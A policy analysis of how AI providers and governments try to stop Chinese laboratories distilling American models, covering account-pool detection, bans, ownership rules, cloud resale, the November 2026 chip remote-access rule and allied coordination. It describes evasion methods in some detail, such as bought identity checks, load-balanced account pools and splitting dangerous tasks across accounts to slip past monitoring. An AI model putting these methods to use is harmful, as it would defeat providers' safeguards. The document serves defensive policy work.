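Payment and network traces are the simplest to compare. Anthropic found shared payment methods among the accounts it linked to DeepSeek. An operator can avoid such matches by getting more cards and addresses, but that costs more.

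Timing is harder to disguise because a pool has to divide its work among accounts. Anthropic saw synchronised traffic across DeepSeek's accounts and interpreted it as load balancing, or spreading requests so that no account gets too many. A provider could test for load balancing by slowing a few suspected accounts. If traffic then rises on others within minutes, the same operator probably controls them all, because unrelated customers would have no reason to react.

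A provider can tell what a group is doing from its requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt instructing Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt is harmless on its own, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

A sudden move to a new model is another sign. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Many ordinary users also try a new model on its first day, so the move is informative only for accounts that other evidence already connects.

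Finding a pool doesn't show who is using it, because payment and network traces lead only to the relay's operator. If a laboratory sends 1,000 requests a day through a pool of 20,000 accounts, each account carries one of its requests every 20 days on average, mixed in with other customers' requests. To find the laboratory, the provider has to group similar requests across the whole pool, regardless of which account sent them.

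Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across conversations. Qian reports that it exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. She doubts it would work as well against someone who splits a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces and sends them through different accounts.

### Bans and usage limits

Anthropic announced new measures against distillation in October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The company restricted changes to conversation history, which distillers had apparently used to extract the model's reasoning. It also gradually cut the quotas of suspected accounts, banned tens of thousands of accounts and charged for some malicious requests even when they produced no usable answer.

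Anthropic claimed that these measures had cut the amount of reasoning text that distillers could extract by 90% to 99%. Even if this is right, a laboratory can still train on final answers, such as working code.

The company also claimed a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its detection system. Zhou doesn't say whether this refers to accounts or requests. If it refers to accounts, a provider with 10 million, as in the earlier example, could wrongly flag up to 10,000. Those errors could make up nearly three in ten flags, even if the system also caught all 24,000 accounts alleged in February. Anthropic acknowledged possible disruption to legitimate customers, along with lost revenue and engineering costs.

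Gradual limits harm wrongly flagged customers less than bans do, because those customers keep some service while staff review their accounts. They may also reveal less about how the provider detects relays. After a ban, the relay operator knows at once which account was caught and can compare it with the surviving accounts to work out what the provider noticed. However, under gradual limits, someone distilling the model can keep collecting answers during the review.

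In November, the lowest price on offer for passing Claude's identity check was close to $10. At $10 each, the 24,000 accounts alleged in February would cost $240,000. If faster bans cut the average number of exchanges per account from 670 to 67, the same 16 million exchanges would take about 240,000 accounts and cost $2.4 million. A large laboratory could afford that, but recruiters might struggle to find so many people willing to pass the check.

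Providers can also restrict the cheapest sources of accounts. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for its education, security-research and start-up programmes, which it said were the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts. This affects relatively few honest users, and they usually have a university or company that can vouch for them.

### Sharing traces between providers

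A relay that loses access to one provider can switch its customers to another. Anthropic made this argument in October when it asked other American providers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences. It had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. These are traces that another company can look for in its own records, such as a network address or a recurring pattern of requests.

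By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. This makes sense because many operators sell several companies' models and probably reuse cards and addresses across them. If one provider finds a pool, the others may be able to close the operator's accounts on their own services before he replaces them.

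Sharing can also spread mistakes. If three providers all ban anyone on a common list, a customer wrongly flagged by one loses access to all three. Each provider should treat a shared indicator as a reason to examine an account, and require evidence from its own records before closing it. Indicators should also expire, because a network address that belonged to a relay in March may belong to an ordinary household by May.

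Members of Congress have proposed government support for this work. The Straits Times reports that a draft bill and a House committee report both favoured a centre for sharing information with the government's help. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes another bill, introduced on 22 October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting them. Providers could combine their findings more easily if they all used the same definition. The bill sets no deadline for the standards.

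### The White House memorandum and H.R. 8283

On 23 April 2026 the White House warned in a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, that Chinese entities were running "industrial-scale" campaigns through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted by Qian. The memorandum describes foreign extraction as a threat to national security and existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets as inadequate against it, according to 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a report from Taiwan. Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) called the administration's position a vow to crack down.

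The administration had done little of this publicly by mid-October. Zhou reports that it had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation and had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List because of it. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, suggested that companies' own defences could reduce the need for the government to act.

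A more specific proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), aims to protect closed-source models that Americans own from theft. The original version would have the government name the foreign actors responsible and put them on the export blacklist, and would let the president freeze their property in the United States. LegisLetter calculates in *H.R. 8283* that the first names could be public within 210 days of enactment. The government would also have to identify sellers of fraudulent account access, so the bill would cover relay operators and their suppliers.

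The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) says this version would require the Commerce Department to share threat information with the owners of American models. Foreign entities that illicitly access the models would face export controls and sanctions. The office estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 and add work for the equivalent of five full-time employees. It expects very few additional people and entities to face penalties.

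Like other lists of names, the sanctions would probably work better against a laboratory with a reputation to protect, such as Moonshot, than against relay operators. Most of the operators in Zhang and colleagues' study had no verifiable identity. The shared information would be more useful than the blacklist for finding relays. Sanctions might also create legal uncertainty for American firms that build on a sanctioned laboratory's models, as Anysphere did with Moonshot's.

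何 reports critics' objection that the bill depends too heavily on breaches of providers' terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and often change. A provider could then widen the scope of a federal sanction by rewriting its terms. The critics want a narrower offence that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. That would cover the conduct Anthropic alleged in February but not a researcher who only broke a contract.

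They also worry that the government could name offenders based on AI companies' claims without independent proof, so they want it to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. This seems reasonable because the companies supplying the evidence compete with the firms they accuse. Some details would have to stay secret, because operators could use a full description of the traces to work out what to change.

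The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still calling for its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. She argued that slowing Chinese copying would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three China bills, mainly about chips and chip-making equipment, to the annual defence package. H.R. 8283 was not one of them, although Congress had yet to release the final text.

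## Closing routes through foreign subsidiaries, cloud platforms and data centres

A large firm can get access without relay services or rented accounts. A Chinese group can register a company in Singapore and buy access in that company's name, using only genuine documents. It can also buy the model through a cloud platform instead of from the provider, or rent chips abroad and run its own model. Closing these routes requires finding out who controls a lawful customer, and the company best placed to ask is often not the one that wants the restriction.

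### Who owns the customer

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation controlled through its ownership from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. The rule includes entities more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the change would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". If that figure is right, Chinese-owned firms were using Claude more than the early prediction of a modest commercial effect implied.

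A group can control a foreign firm even when its indirect stake is below the ownership limit. Suppose a group in Hangzhou owns 80% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 70% of an Irish holding company, which owns 80% of the Dutch firm that wants an account. The group's economic share of the Dutch firm is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448, or 44.8%, which is below the limit. But because there is a majority stake at every step, the group can normally choose the directors of the Singapore company and, through them, the directors of the Irish and Dutch companies.

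Anthropic didn't say in its announcement which method it uses. The announcement's general wording on control would cover the Dutch firm under either method, but a provider that automates the check has to choose one. Following the majorities is better because the concern is who can give the firm orders, not who receives its profits.

The group can also split a majority stake between companies it owns. If it wholly owns both holding companies, and one has 30% of the Dutch firm and the other 25%, the group owns 55%. Checking each direct shareholder separately would reveal no majority owner.

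Some arrangements escape a percentage test however carefully the provider adds up the stakes.

| Arrangement | Stake on paper | Who may be in control |
|---|---|---|
| Joint venture with a European partner | Exactly 50%, which is not more than 50% | The Chinese partner, if the contract lets it run the business |
| Shares with extra votes | 20% | The holder of that 20%, who has 71% of the votes if each of its shares carries ten |
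| Control by contract | None | A company that supplies the firm's money or software on condition that it makes the main decisions |
| Nominee owner | 100% in the name of a local person | Whoever the local person has agreed to obey |
| Private owner | 100% in the name of someone living in Shanghai | That person, although the 50% test mentions only companies |

Anthropic's broader control test could cover all of these, but the company has to find them first. It can ask a business customer for a chart of its owners up to the ultimate parent, and for a signed statement of who appoints its directors. A nominee may lie, but Anthropic might still detect the link if staff log in with the parent's email addresses or the parent pays the bill. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers in September 2025, so it can't investigate each one this closely, and it would make sense to start with the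 heaviest users.

The control test is also less predictable than the 50% ownership test. A start-up in Paris with a 15% Chinese investor can easily see that it is below the 50% threshold, but it can't be sure how Anthropic will judge that investor's seat on the board.

Other providers appear to ask less about ownership. OpenAI's published list is based on the country where a customer uses the API. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that Anthropic described itself in July 2026 as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled firms, including subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. This is Anthropic's description of its competitors, but it is consistent with what is known about how Microsoft sells OpenAI's models.

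### Models sold through a cloud platform

When a firm buys access to a model through a cloud platform, the platform has the firm's name and company documents, but the model provider may have neither. The contract between the provider and the platform determines whether the provider's restrictions apply to the firm.

Anthropic's usage policy covers people who reach its models through cloud platforms. By contrast, OpenAI's restrictions on China did not extend to Microsoft's Azure cloud there, as Liu reported in *OpenAI’s China Ban Doesn’t Apply to Microsoft’s Azure China*.

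Microsoft's business with Chinese companies has since become large. TelecomLive's *Microsoft’s fastest-growing AI market is the one America fears most* relays a Bloomberg report that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, has been Microsoft's largest AI customer in recent years. ByteDance was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, mostly for OpenAI's models. Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent also spent heavily.

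Microsoft sells Chinese firms access to OpenAI models hosted outside China, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Sells OpenAI Models to Major Chinese Tech Firms Through Azure*. It sells only to established corporate customers and monitors use automatically, but OpenAI has still told Microsoft privately that it worries about copying.

Hosting a model abroad makes it harder for anyone in China to seize the weights, but the customer still receives the model's answers. Selling only to established companies keeps out shell firms and relay operators, but it lets in the groups that Anthropic's ownership rule excludes. The monitoring might catch distillation, but a high volume of requests isn't enough to identify it, because a company that builds a large product on a model also sends millions of requests.

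Microsoft's position is defensible, because these sales were apparently lawful and a known customer with a billion-dollar account has reason to avoid losing it. But a platform with that much revenue at stake has little reason to enforce another company's policy strictly. A provider that wants its restriction enforced should therefore make enforcement a term of its contract with the platform. The platform would have to verify each large customer's ultimate parent and close barred accounts within a fixed time, and an outside auditor would check a sample. Because the platform may compete with the provider and want to protect its customer list, it could report the parent's country without naming the customer.

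A government that writes its own restriction should require the cloud platform to verify customers, because the platform has their documents. If the law binds only the model provider, the provider can truthfully say that it doesn't know who the customers are.

### The reports about Ant and ByteDance

The best-documented case of firms getting round the ownership rule comes from a Financial Times report published on 2 July 2026. The report relied on people familiar with the matter, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports*.

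OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* summarises the claim that Ant, the Chinese payments group, gave employees corporate Claude accounts, which they used through the company's intranet, connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance allegedly did not arrange access itself, but in 2026 it began letting engineers claim personal Claude subscriptions as expenses, according to five employees. Free Press Journal adds that the engineers connected through VPNs, and that some unnamed companies used foreign subsidiaries together with Microsoft's Azure.

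Anthropic responded that it prohibits access from China and works with its partners to find and ban accounts that break its rules. Free Press Journal includes no reply from Ant, ByteDance or Microsoft. It also cites the Financial Times as saying that these practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no US or Chinese law, so the firms risked little more than losing their accounts.

An ownership check suits the Ant case well. A location check could easily miss the traffic, because it would seem to come from Singapore, a country Anthropic serves. But the accounts were corporate, and a search for the parent company would show that it is in China.

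The same check wouldn't stop ByteDance's engineers, because someone who buys a personal subscription doesn't have to name an employer. Anthropic would have to rely on the location and identity checks it uses for other individuals. The reimbursement records would prove the connection, but ByteDance holds them. A firm that reimburses personal subscriptions also gives up some control, because its code passes through accounts it doesn't manage, and this may deter more cautious firms.

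### The US rule on rented computing power

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access to chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that gives barred companies a large amount of computing power. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability that the chips are going to such a data centre. The bureau decides applications case by case.

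A company is barred if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China.

"Large" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), summed over all the chips. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. National Law Review (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, 334 of the newer B200s or 223 B300s exceed the threshold. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive chips totalling more than twice this threshold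 each year without a licence.

A laboratory that stayed just below the threshold could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. If 757 H100s ran for a year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. They would take roughly ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. But the same chips could run an open-weight model for many users, or fine-tune one on answers distilled from a stronger model.

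WilmerHale reads the threshold as applying to the total that a data centre provides to all barred companies, so three Chinese customers with 300 H100s each would together exceed it. Sites that share work as a single system count as one data centre, even if only a digital connection links them. A company could rent 700 H100s at each of three unconnected sites, 2,100 in all, without exceeding the threshold at any of them, though BIS might consider the sites linked if the company ran one training job across all three.

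#### Asking about the customer's customers

A chip supplier must get information on how the data centre checks its customers. The checks must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries, so that a barred group can't get round the ban by spinning off a subsidiary. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

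These questions cover more than the licence requirement does. For example, a data centre would have to report a French customer's 15% Chinese shareholder, but that stake alone would not make the customer a barred company. Jones Day says the barred companies include any owned or controlled by people in the listed countries, but the rule's own summary defines them by where they are headquartered.

The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts providing computing power above the threshold to barred companies, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers must warn buyers about this.

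A data centre that was already providing this much computing power before publication must obtain its licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", so applying in the last week will probably be too late. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would exempt the operator from.

The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. This lets a shopping or video company keep renting chips abroad for its recommendations. However, the same chips can train a language model, so the exemption depends on the data centre's operator noticing when a customer starts using them for something else.

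The rule has a larger gap inside the United States. National Law Review points out that chips installed in an American data centre have not been exported, so the rule's text doesn't cover a barred company that rents them there.

#### Models trained or supplied for a barred company

The rule covers a data centre's permitted customers when they train models for barred companies, as well as when they provide models to them, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If it did not cover training, a Chinese laboratory could hire a Singapore start-up to rent the chips, train the model and hand over the weights.

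The provision is harder to apply to a company that serves many customers with one model. Suppose a provider runs a model on 5,000 H100s in Japan, and a Chinese group's subsidiary sends a tenth of the requests. The subsidiary's share equals 500 chips, which is below the threshold, but if every chip running the model counts, the total is more than six times the threshold. The data centre also can't calculate the subsidiary's share, since only the provider knows how much each customer uses.

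#### When the rule took effect

Published accounts disagree about the dates because several events happened within five days. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) says the rule took effect immediately on Monday 16 November. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* says it starts after 90 days, but that is the term for existing services. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the correct sequence for filing, publication and comments.

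| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2026 | Date on the BIS press release, which WilmerHale gives as the date of issue |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule is published and takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | Last day to complete shipments that were already on their way, 30 days after publication |
| 19 January 2027 | Comments close |
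| 17 February 2027 | The 90-day term for existing services ends |

### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", because barred companies already needed a licence to receive the chips themselves.

This argument is stronger for rented chips than for a hosted model. The chip is a controlled item that has physically left the United States, and export law has long restricted what buyers do with such items. The regulations also treat a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer. BIS had already made some chip sales subject to conditions on remote access. A January 2026 Federal Register rule on exports to China required the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

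The best evidence that BIS lacks power over remote access is its own support for the Remote Access Security Act, which it would hardly have needed if it already had that power. BIS might reply that it wanted Congress to remove any doubt. The bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Michael Lawler, told Congress that physical export controls do not apply to remote access, according to ETV Bharat. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the next Congress will have to start again.

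In October 2023, BIS restricted chip exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or another listed country. More contentiously, it now says that this restriction already covered a data centre abroad if such an entity bought the chips or remotely used more than half of the total computing power. WilmerHale quotes BIS as saying that companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure".

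The older control and the new one can give opposite results. If a Chinese company rents 500 of the 600 H100s in a small data centre, the data centre is below the new control's threshold, but by BIS's reading the older control has covered it since 2023, because the company uses 83% of the chips. If the company instead rents 4,000 of the 10,000 chips at a large site, only the new control applies, because the company uses less than half of them.

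Nvidia seems to have used a similar dividing line. In early November it told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. A site with 10,000 H100s could meet that condition and still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese firms, more than six times what the new rule allows without a licence.

BIS's reading is plausible for a data centre built for a single Chinese tenant, since the chips there can be said to be "for" that tenant. It is much less convincing as an account of what companies in general should have known. The 2023 text did not mention remote access or a 50% test, and BIS's published advice suggested the opposite of its current reading. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney write that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

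A data centre supplier that sold in good faith must now decide whether to disclose old sales to BIS. Disclosure would give the agency evidence of a violation that a court might never have found, but if the supplier stays silent and BIS's reading of the rules prevails, it loses the credit that regulators usually give for voluntary disclosure.

### What it would take to cover API access

The November rule governs chips and computing power. It does not require a licence when someone in a restricted country, or a Chinese-owned subsidiary in London, uses an American model through an API. It affects a model provider only if its models run in foreign data centres, so a provider that serves everyone from the United States is unaffected.

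The government would need a firmer legal basis to regulate API access in the same way, because it is still disputed whether access to a model is an export. Lawler has presented his bill as part of the answer. In a statement to Fortune (2026), he connected it to Anthropic's allegation that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had copied Claude through thousands of fake accounts. Free Press Journal also reports the allegation but includes no reply from Alibaba.

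The bill alone would probably not be enough. It would let BIS regulate remote use of technology it already controls, but the November rule removed the only entry for model weights from the control list. BIS would also have to write a new entry for models.

Most parts of the computing rule have a possible equivalent for API access, though some would work less well.

| Rule for computing power | Equivalent for API access | Main difficulty |
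|---|---|---|
| Licence above 12 million TPP | Licence above a monthly number of tokens | A few requests can be enough to produce a hacking tool |
| Linked data centres count as one | Linked accounts count as one | The provider has to discover the links |
| Chip suppliers ask about a data centre's customers | Providers ask about a cloud platform's customers | The platform may not want to show a competitor its customer list |
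| No answer creates a presumption of knowledge | A business that won't name its ultimate parent loses access | Some honest private firms will refuse |
| 90 days for existing services | A similar term for existing customers | A laboratory can use the time to collect answers |

With a usage threshold, providers would not have to check every customer. If 1% of 300,000 business customers exceeded it, the provider would need ownership documents from 3,000 firms, which a compliance department could handle. But suppose the threshold is a billion tokens a month and a laboratory wants ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or ten billion tokens in total. Collecting them within a month through one corporate account would exceed the threshold tenfold, but the laboratory could stay far below it by spreading them over 24,000 accounts, each using about 417,000 tokens.

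The method would therefore work best against a group that buys openly through a subsidiary, as Ant reportedly did. A relay service could stay below the threshold by adding accounts, unless the provider had already linked them. A licence requirement would still cover more companies than Anthropic's own ownership rule, because it would bind every American provider and cloud platform, so a barred group could not simply switch from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's.

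## Agreeing common rules among allied governments

A licence requirement binding every American provider would still leave a gap, because those providers would continue to serve customers in most other countries. Someone in Shanghai can pose as one of those customers, and will choose the country where an account is cheapest. Allied governments could narrow this gap with common rules, but they have lost access to some American models themselves, so they have reason to ask what they would get in return.

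### The cheapest country sets the price

Suppose an evader needs one verified account, which can come from any country. Sellers charge $200 for an account opened in country A, $60 in country B and $12 in country C. These prices are invented, but sellers have offered to get a buyer through an identity check for about $10.

The evader buys from C, which has the lowest of the three prices, $12. As long as C stays cheapest, nothing A or B does changes what he pays. If A's government cracks down on sellers until its accounts cost $1,000, he still pays $12. If C's government does the same until its accounts cost $100, he moves to B and pays $60. C's crackdown then raises the price of its own accounts by $88 but his costs by only $48.

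Providers can change this with checks after entry, because they decide how closely to watch accounts from each country. Evaders care about the monthly cost of an account, which is its price divided by the number of months it lasts. The table shows this cost, excluding the subscription.

| How long accounts last | From A | From B | From C | Evader's best price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months everywhere | $33 | $10 | $2 | $2 |
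| One month everywhere | $200 | $60 | $12 | $12 |
| One month in A and B, three days in C | $200 | $60 | $120 | $60 |

Faster bans in every country multiply the evader's costs by six, but he still buys in C. If the provider also watches accounts from C more closely, he moves to B and pays thirty times the original price, without any government changing its law. However, honest users in C then face more checks than anyone else. The provider also has to find out which country is cheapest, and that can change from month to month.

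The argument is weaker for someone who needs thousands of accounts, because too few people in C may be willing to open them. If C can supply only 5,000 of the 24,000 accounts a laboratory wants, the laboratory has to buy the other 19,000 in B, paying $60,000 in C and $1.14 million in B. Tightening B's rules then matters a great deal, even though accounts in C are cheaper.

Chip controls have already moved evasion from one country to another. After the United States tightened its rules in 2023 to stop Chinese AI companies from ordering chips through overseas affiliates, many rented computing power abroad instead, especially in Southeast Asia, according to an AFP report in The Korea Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026).

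Since the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, Moonshot has tried harder to rent it in Europe, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The rule also covers American chips in Europe, so renting there would help only if a data centre's operator got a licence, stayed below the threshold or failed to ask who its customers were.

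### What a common standard would contain

The governments would first have to agree which models to cover. Otherwise, a cloud platform in a country that exempts a model could serve customers barred from using it elsewhere. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while the American control on weights that BIS removed in November began at 10<sup>26</sup>. The European threshold triggers safety duties rather than limits on access. Tests of hacking ability would measure the danger better, but the American benchmarking process is classified, and a parliament can't easily adopt a definition that its members can't see. A government that funds a national AI developer also has an interest in a threshold just high enough to exempt that developer's model.

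The standard should define barred users by where they are and who ultimately controls them. If allied governments adopted the same ownership test, a Chinese group that one provider refuses could not use its London subsidiary to buy a similar model from another. A nationality test would conflict with discrimination law in some countries. Britain's Equality Act 2010, for example, treats refusing someone a service because of their nationality as race discrimination unless other legislation allows it. Governments will find it harder to agree on which countries to bar. The American rule on rented computing covers 22 countries and Macau, and a government whose exporters depend on China may want a shorter list, or one limited to military and intelligence users.

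Minimum identity and ownership checks would raise the price of an account in C. The standard could require a document and a live selfie from users who look suspicious or want dangerous capabilities, and could require large business customers to name their ultimate parent company. European data protection law makes both checks harder. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that uses face measurements to identify someone generally needs that person's explicit consent or a specific legal basis. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if users who refuse lose their accounts, so the EU would probably have to legislate. Ownership is harder to check because in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of company owners to the general public, finding that it interfered too seriously with the owners' privacy. Banks can still consult these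 registers for their customer checks, and a new law could give model providers the same right.

Mutual recognition would let a hospital verified in France use a British provider's model without sending its papers again. This would save honest customers trouble, which might make stricter checks easier to accept. But it could also undo those checks, because if country A accepts accounts verified in country C, an evader can get into A for $12 instead of $200. Governments should therefore recognise only verifiers that have passed an audit. They should also recognise refusals, so that a shell company turned away in one country can't apply in the next. But few governments will like being bound by a foreign contractor's decision about a firm in their own territory.

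If AI providers shared data on the operators they ban, a relay service that lost its accounts with an American provider could not open new accounts with a Canadian provider. Each record could contain just a payment card or network address, the reason for the ban, the strength of the evidence and an expiry date. Much of this is personal data, so a European company needs a legal basis to share it and safeguards to send it to most countries outside the EU. The GDPR has stricter rules for data on criminal offences, which might include an accusation of payment fraud.

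Converting phone numbers into scrambled codes before sharing them would give limited protection. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so anyone who knows the method can scramble them all and look for matches. A joint body could prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation and comparing the codes itself. The codes would probably still count as personal data, but a leaked list would be far less useful.

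Making identity brokers liable would target the supply of cheap accounts. When a broker pays a villager to pass an identity check, laws against forgery and identity theft fit poorly because the papers are genuine and the villager has agreed. The standard could make it an offence to pay or recruit someone to pass an identity check for an account that a stranger will use. It would have to exempt IT managers who set up accounts for colleagues, and it should be lenient with the villager, who earns about a dollar.

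Countries where brokers recruit have little to gain from prosecuting them, and this is the main obstacle to prosecution. The trade brings in some money, and most complaints come from foreign companies. Extradition also usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries, so a broker is generally safe from extradition in a country that hasn't adopted the offence.

Without audits, a provider or platform could claim to meet the standard while approving its largest customers without the required checks. Accredited testers could try to open accounts with documents that should be rejected and report how many attempts succeed. If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 3%. Providers will resist showing outsiders how they detect evasion, and governments may not want foreign inspectors near models that their own intelligence agencies use. National auditors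 would avoid both problems, but each government would then be assessing its own country's companies.

Wrongly blocked users need a way to appeal, especially once countries share flags and a mistake in one can get a user blocked in all the others. The standard could require a reason for each ban, a human decision on each appeal within ten working days, and limited service in the meantime. If the appeal succeeds, every country that received the flag would have to delete it. The GDPR already gives people a right to human review of some automated decisions that seriously affect them. Providers will object that relay operators also file appeals, partly to learn how they were detected, and intelligence agencies won't want to reveal their sources. An independent reviewer could see all the evidence and tell the user only its general nature.

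### Forms of agreement

Which countries need to agree depends on the rule. Only a few countries have a company that runs a frontier model, so their governments could impose the definitions, checks and audits on nearly every relevant provider. Holding brokers liable requires action by the countries where brokers find recruits, and most of those countries have no provider to protect.

#### The Wassenaar Arrangement

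The Wassenaar Arrangement is a forum in which 42 states, including Russia, coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civil and military uses. Members agree on lists of controlled items, and each applies the lists under its own law. It is not a treaty, and no member can veto another's exports. Its main advantage is that many countries already copy its lists, so one new entry could take effect in dozens of legal systems.

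In 2013 the arrangement's members added controls on "intrusion software", meaning software designed to defeat a computer's defences and extract data. They wanted to stop Western companies selling surveillance tools to governments known to abuse human rights. Some technology companies objected that the wording was broad enough to hinder researchers who test systems and share information about threats. A definition of dangerous models could easily cause the same problem.

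Changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists need consensus, so Russia can veto any standard that bars Russians. In 2022 and 2023, Russia blocked proposed controls on technologies such as quantum computers and chip-making equipment. Singapore, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates are not members, so a new entry would not commit some of the third countries that matter most. Members also have to consider whether an item is available outside the group, and strong Chinese open-weight models would count against listing on those grounds. The relay trade would count against it too, because members must consider whether they can control an item's export effectively.

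#### Parallel controls by a smaller group

When Russia blocked those proposals, several members wrote similar controls into their own laws. Spain restricted quantum computers with more than 34 qubits, the basic units of quantum information, if their error rates were low enough. The Netherlands restricted chip-making equipment, and Britain and Canada followed with their own controls in 2024. The countries' control lists had largely converged by 2025, so this method can work without a treaty or a hostile member's consent.

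Parallel controls don't oblige any country to enforce them, though, and their texts can diverge as each country amends its own. A small group also leaves out most of the countries where accounts are cheap. That gap matters less for hosted models than for machinery, because a provider inside the group can apply the group's checks to customers anywhere.

The most likely base for such a group is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chain security that began in December 2025. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries as participants, plus the EU and Taiwan. He reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best-placed initiative of its kind. Canada's absence is particularly odd for model access, because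 the country has its own AI developer, Cohere.

#### Licence exceptions

The United States could instead reward countries that adopt equivalent controls. In 2024 it created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, which lets exporters send certain quantum and chip-making items without a licence to countries with matching rules. A similar exception for models would give allies licence-free access in return for adopting controls. Each ally could write the controls to suit its own legal system, and Washington would not have to negotiate a common text.

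However, an exception to a licence requirement matters only if the requirement exists, and the United States currently has none for hosted models. The American government alone would also decide whether a country's controls are equivalent, and could withdraw the exception at will. An ally with good laws but poor enforcement might keep the exception for years and become the easiest exempt country to use for getting round the limits.

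#### Peer review

Governments have dealt with a similar problem in money laundering, where criminals look for the country with the laxest banks. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations, including rules on identifying customers and owners. Assessors from other countries examine whether a country has the right laws and whether they work in practice. The FATF publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere tend to check customers from those countries more closely.

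This model fits AI access well because providers could check accounts from a listed country more closely, as they would for country C in the table. It also gives governments without an AI industry a reason to act. The United Arab Emirates was on the FATF's list of countries under increased monitoring from 2022 to 2024 and made reforms to get off it.

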